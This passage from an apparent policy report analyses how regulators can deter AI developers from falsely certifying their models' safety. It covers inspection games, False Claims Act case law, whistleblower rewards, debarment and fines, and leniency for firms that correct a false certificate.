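Michael Maschler worked out this reply in 1966, long before Tsebelis wrote. The inspector commits to the same check rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, or a slightly higher one, and the other side always obeys the law. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this result and gives a short proof for the two-by-two game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, also concludes that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections.

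Tsebelis claimed that his result holds even when one side moves first, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to cut back. But a binding commitment would prevent the police from cutting back, which makes larger penalties useful again. If the supplier stood to lose $360 million, the ministry could commit to checking 6% of certificates instead of 11% and still deter it.

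The promise to check is hard to keep once every supplier is honest, because each check then costs $2 million and finds nothing. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. A ministry could draw contract numbers in public, pay for the checks in advance, and give the budget to a body that cannot spend it on anything else. The back-checks in Gujarat worked similarly, since the researchers had fixed the 20% rate and drew the readings at random.

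In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them. The party obeys the law while visits remain and breaks it at every opportunity once they run out. A ministry that can afford five checks a year should therefore keep secret how many it has left, or draw lots separately for each certificate to decide whether to check it.

If the budget is too small to deter everyone, spreading it evenly may deter no one. Suppose the ministry can check only 6 of 100 certificates, and at that rate every supplier still profits from lying. If it announces that all six checks will fall on 50 particular contracts, the rate for those contracts rises to 12%, which in this example is enough to make lying unprofitable. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy, and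 found support for the theory in Belgian police data on traffic.

### The False Claims Act

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government payment, or makes a false statement material to one, liable for three times the government's loss. It also sets a civil penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

"Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it as well as lying, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A supplier that signs a certificate after its engineers have warned it of a successful attack cannot defend itself by saying that it never read their report.

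A firm can also be liable under the Act without signing a certificate. Courts call this implied certification, because a firm that asks for payment implies that it has met the important conditions. The Supreme Court accepted a limited version of this theory in Escobar in 2016. In that case, a teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic whose staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision, and the clinic had billed the public health programme for her care.

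A lower court had held that a claim is false if the claimant breaks any condition of payment without disclosing it. The Supreme Court was more cautious in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, accepting liability where a claim makes specific representations about the goods or services and failing to disclose a material breach makes those representations misleading half-truths (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2020, a law firm's copy of the opinion).

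Bradley's *A Decade Later, Escobar Is Still Shaping FCA Cases* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that courts then disagreed about whether every claim must meet those two conditions or whether they were only an example. *Escobar at Ten*, by Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, says the decision "continues to baffle litigants and courts alike". An express certificate avoids most of this dispute because the false statement is in writing. The relying party must still prove materiality, meaning that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay.

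### Showing that the certificate mattered

The Act defines a material statement as one with a natural tendency to influence payment. In Escobar, the Court called this standard "demanding". A statement does not meet it merely because the government could have refused to pay. If the government knows that a supplier has broken a requirement and still pays in full, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material (quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Approves Implied False Certification Theory*).

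A ministry can lose its claim over a false certificate through its own conduct. Suppose an outside researcher shows the ministry that the model completes the attack the certificate ruled out, and the ministry pays the next instalment anyway because the project is behind schedule. The supplier will argue that the certificate was a formality. The ministry should suspend payment while it investigates, or record in writing why it is still paying and that it keeps its right to recover the money.

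Calling a statement "material" in the contract helps to show that it is, but doesn't settle the question. Squire Patton Boggs (2017) reports a case against the City of Brockton in Massachusetts, where a grant form described the applicant's statements as material. The court counted this in favour of materiality, but also relied on how central non-discriminatory policing was to the grant. If a drafter labels every line of a form "material", the label becomes weaker evidence for the line that matters.

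A claim can fail the test even when the falsehood is proven. An informant accused Jiaherb, an importer of Chinese herbs, of relabelling products to avoid customs duties, and proved 212 instances at trial. He lost because he could not show how the new names had changed the duties owed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Taking Escobar Seriously* (2019). Before signing, the ministry should record that it would reject a model with the capability, or how much less it would pay for one. That record also helps a court calculate the loss, which the court will then triple.

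### When a supplier can rely on someone else's certificate

Most certifiers depend on statements from firms further down the supply chain. Govplace, which sold computer products to the US government, had to supply goods made in the United States or certain other countries. It bought many of them from a distributor, Ingram Micro, which certified that they qualified. An informant alleged that some came from China and that Govplace had been reckless to believe the distributor.

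In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Govplace, holding that such a contractor is "ordinarily entitled to rely" on its supplier's certification. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, the informant's evidence failed because an email about a product's possible foreign origin reached Govplace only after the sale, and the informant could not show that anyone at Govplace had read a competitor's price list. Government officials had also reviewed Govplace's use of the distributor's certificates without objecting, which helped its case.

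The defence is weaker if a warning arrives before the sale. A contractor cannot purposely ignore a warning, but it does not have to search extensively for one. This leaves a gap in a relying party's protection, because each firm in a chain can honestly rely on the one below until only the lowest has said anything false, and that firm may be abroad or bankrupt.

A contract can require the main supplier to refund money for any false statement about components, whoever was at fault, and leave fraud law for those who knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. The relying party can also demand a certificate directly from the component's maker. Its officials should not approve a supplier's system of certificates unless they have tested it, because the supplier may later use their approval as a defence.

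### How rewards raise the chance of catching a lie

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the informant normally receives 15% to 25%. If it declines and the informant wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%.

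In December 2025 Ceratizit USA, a North Carolina distributor of tungsten carbide for cutting tools, agreed to pay $54.4 million to settle a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The government alleged that the company had shipped Chinese goods through Taiwan and declared them Taiwanese to avoid tariffs, in effect certifying that they were not Chinese, and that it had used the wrong customs codes. Mark Stover, who brought the lawsuit, was to receive about $9.75 million, or 18%, according to the Justice Department's *Ceratizit USA LLC Agrees to Pay $54.4M to Settle False Claims Act*. No court found the company liable. Crowell & Moring's *Record-Setting False Claims Act Settlement Highlights DOJ Commitment to Customs Enforcement* (2025) describes the settlement as probably the largest under the Act in a customs case.

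A customs officer looking at a tungsten rod can hardly tell where somebody made it, whereas an employee or a competitor may know. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Continues to Use False Claims Act to Address Customs Violations* (2026) calls the informant's share a tangible incentive for such people to come forward. In the invented example, suppose that ten employees know the certificate is false and that each decides independently whether to report it:

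| Who might expose the lie | Chance of catching it | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Official checks only | 5% | $380 million |
| Also ten employees, each 2% likely to report | 22% | $69 million |
| The same employees, each 10% likely because of a reward | 67% | $10 million |

Real employees influence one another, so these figures are less precise than they look. The Ceratizit settlement also cannot show that Stover would have stayed silent without a reward. But the table shows why a reward of a fifth of the recovery can cost the authority less than a large staff of inspectors.

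Rewarding informants for suing works slowly. Stover sued in 2022, the litigation took about three years, and the alleged false declarations continued until March 2024. A ministry worried about an attack needs the information within days, so it should also reward informants for telling it directly. The legality of informants' suits is also not fully settled. Several appeals courts have upheld them, but a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that they were unconstitutional.

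An informant can expose only what somebody knows. If every tester has missed a model's dangerous capability, a reward for informants won't reveal it, although the ministry could separately offer to pay outsiders who manage to elicit it.

### Prison, debarment and loss of the licence

The False Claims Act protects public money. An AI developer that falsely certifies its model to a licensing authority may never ask the government for payment, so the authority needs other penalties. US law offers several:

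| Penalty | What the authority has to show | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | A material falsehood and at least reckless disregard, on the balance of probabilities | The firm |
| Perjury | A sworn statement that the signer did not believe, beyond reasonable doubt | The signer |
| False-statement crime | A knowing and wilful material falsehood to federal officials, beyond reasonable doubt; no oath needed | The signer, and possibly the firm |
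| Debarment | Conduct that makes the firm an unfit supplier, on the balance of probabilities | The firm and its staff |
| Loss of the licence | Whatever the licence or the law behind it requires | The firm and its customers |

Perjury and the crime of making a false statement each carry up to five years in prison. These penalties apply to the person who signs the certificate, which matters because a manager may earn a bonus from the sale while shareholders pay the fine. But a prosecutor has to prove what the signer believed, so the party relying on the certificate should specify which position must sign it. SB 1047 did not do this for its certificate of absence.

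Debarment, which bars a supplier from future government contracts, usually lasts up to three years in the United States. It costs a firm most when the government is its main customer. A supplier that expects $100 million of profit from later contracts loses that amount without a court having to calculate damages, while one that planned only a single sale loses nothing.

The threat of a ban is weak against a supplier that the government cannot replace. A ministry that runs its network defence on one company's model would harm itself by banning the company, and both sides know it. Licences have the same problem, since withdrawing one also cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. The Gujarat regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit. When officials are reluctant to impose a penalty, p falls. If they impose a $180 million penalty in only half of the cases they detect,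 a supplier with a 10% chance of detection faces an effective p of 5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $380 million to deter it. Smaller steps, such as suspending one use of the model or barring the supplier from new work only, are easier to carry out.

### Do heavy penalties teach firms not to look?

Critics of heavy penalties say that firms will respond by avoiding finding out whether their certificates are true. The invented example supports this if the law punishes only certifiers who knew their certificate was false. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has the capability, and a test that would settle the question costs $1 million. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of earning $20 million, which averages $15 million after paying for the test. If it does not test, it can sign without knowing and earn the full $20 million.

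A larger fine for lying cannot reduce the $5 million that the supplier gains by not looking, because the fine never applies to a supplier that hasn't looked. Heavier fines can even increase this gain. When the fine is small, a supplier that finds the capability can still profit by lying, so it loses less by looking. How often real firms choose not to look is hard to measure, because the decision leaves few records.

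Punishing reckless disregard removes part of the advantage of staying ignorant. It catches a firm that ignores warnings, but a firm that arranges never to receive any may escape. In the Govplace case, the trial court defined reckless disregard as something worse than gross negligence. A duty to inquire works better, because skipping the test then becomes an offence, whatever the model can do. If inspectors would catch half of the suppliers that skip the test when they ask for the records, a fine of just over $10 million is enough to remove the $5 million gain. That is far below the fine needed to deter a lie, because a skipped test is easier to prove.

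Punishing every false certificate equally would also make firms look for the capability, but it would burden the careful ones. A clean test in the ministry's plan still left a 5% chance that the model had the capability. If half of these errors were later discovered, and each discovery cost the supplier its $20 million profit plus a $180 million penalty, an honest supplier would face an expected loss of $5 million, a quarter of its profit. It would raise its price or decline to bid. A fairer contract takes back the profit on any false certificate and reserves the $180 million penalty for suppliers that lied or skipped the required steps.

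Firms can protect themselves from penalties by signing something vague. Narrower wording can sometimes be more honest, though. For example, contractors asked about Anthropic's products were advised to certify only what they had checked. The relying party can prevent evasive wording by writing the certificate itself and including a separate box for "we have not checked this", with a lower price or tighter limits on use for firms that tick it.

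Vague wording also gives a dishonest signer only limited protection. In a 2023 case about the supermarket company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant believed at the time. A firm that thought its statement was false cannot defend itself with a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers found later.

### Making it worthwhile to correct a false certificate

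A supplier may sign the certificate in good faith and discover the capability months later. Facing the full penalty for admitting this would give it a reason to keep quiet. Under the False Claims Act, a court may reduce the damages from three times the loss to as little as twice the loss if the firm reports everything it knows within 30 days of first learning of the violation. The firm must also cooperate fully and report before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation.

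The discount for reporting is too small in many cases. In the invented example, with the full price as the loss, a supplier that reports gives up its $20 million profit and pays $200 million. If it stays silent, it risks losing $320 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above about 69%. At 10%, silence costs $32 million on average, so the ministry would have to cut the penalty for a supplier that reports to less than $12 million. At 5%, silence costs $16 million on average, so a supplier would lose more by reporting even if it paid no penalty, because it would still give up its $20 million profit.

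Rewards for informants make leniency work better because they make silence riskier. At the 67% chance of detection in the earlier table, staying quiet costs $214 million and reporting under the Act's terms costs $220 million. A slightly larger discount would make reporting cheaper than staying quiet.

If leniency is too generous, a supplier may lie first and confess only if it becomes more likely to be caught. The Act's 30-day limit helps prevent this, because the 30 days have already started if the supplier knew the truth when it signed. SB 1047's protection for good-faith errors also depended on reporting within 30 days after training. A ministry can make the supplier give up any profit it made after discovering the problem, and limit the lower penalty to suppliers that carried out the required tests.

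### Fines against a catastrophe or a very large developer

To deter a deliberate lie, a fine must outweigh the gain, allowing for the chance of escape, but it does not have to equal the harm. A supplier with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for a $10 billion disaster. But if it stood to gain $20 million from a lie and would lose all its assets if caught, lying would be unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeded 2%.

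Fines do much less to make such a supplier careful. Suppose another round of testing costs $30 million and reduces the chance of the $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The testing saves the public $100 million on average. The supplier cannot lose more than its $1 billion, so the testing saves it at most $10 million on average, and it will not test voluntarily. The authority has to require the testing, or require enough insurance that an insurer will demand it.

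For the largest developers, the gain from a false certificate can exceed the maximum fine. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would earn an extra $1 billion by launching a model on time instead of delaying it to add safeguards. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 11 minutes of its revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeated violation is about half an hour's. Even if the developer also lost the $1 billion when caught, neither fine would deter the lie unless detection were almost certain. On the same assumption, the European maximum of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, would be enough if the chance of detection were above 40%.

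Legislators could raise the limits, but if p is 10% the fine would have to exceed $9 billion, and a court might hesitate to impose it for a false statement that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Suspending sales of the model is easier to scale, because each month of suspension costs the developer roughly what a month of sales would have earned. It also stops further use through the developer's own service, as the regulators' refusal to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels kept those cars off sale.
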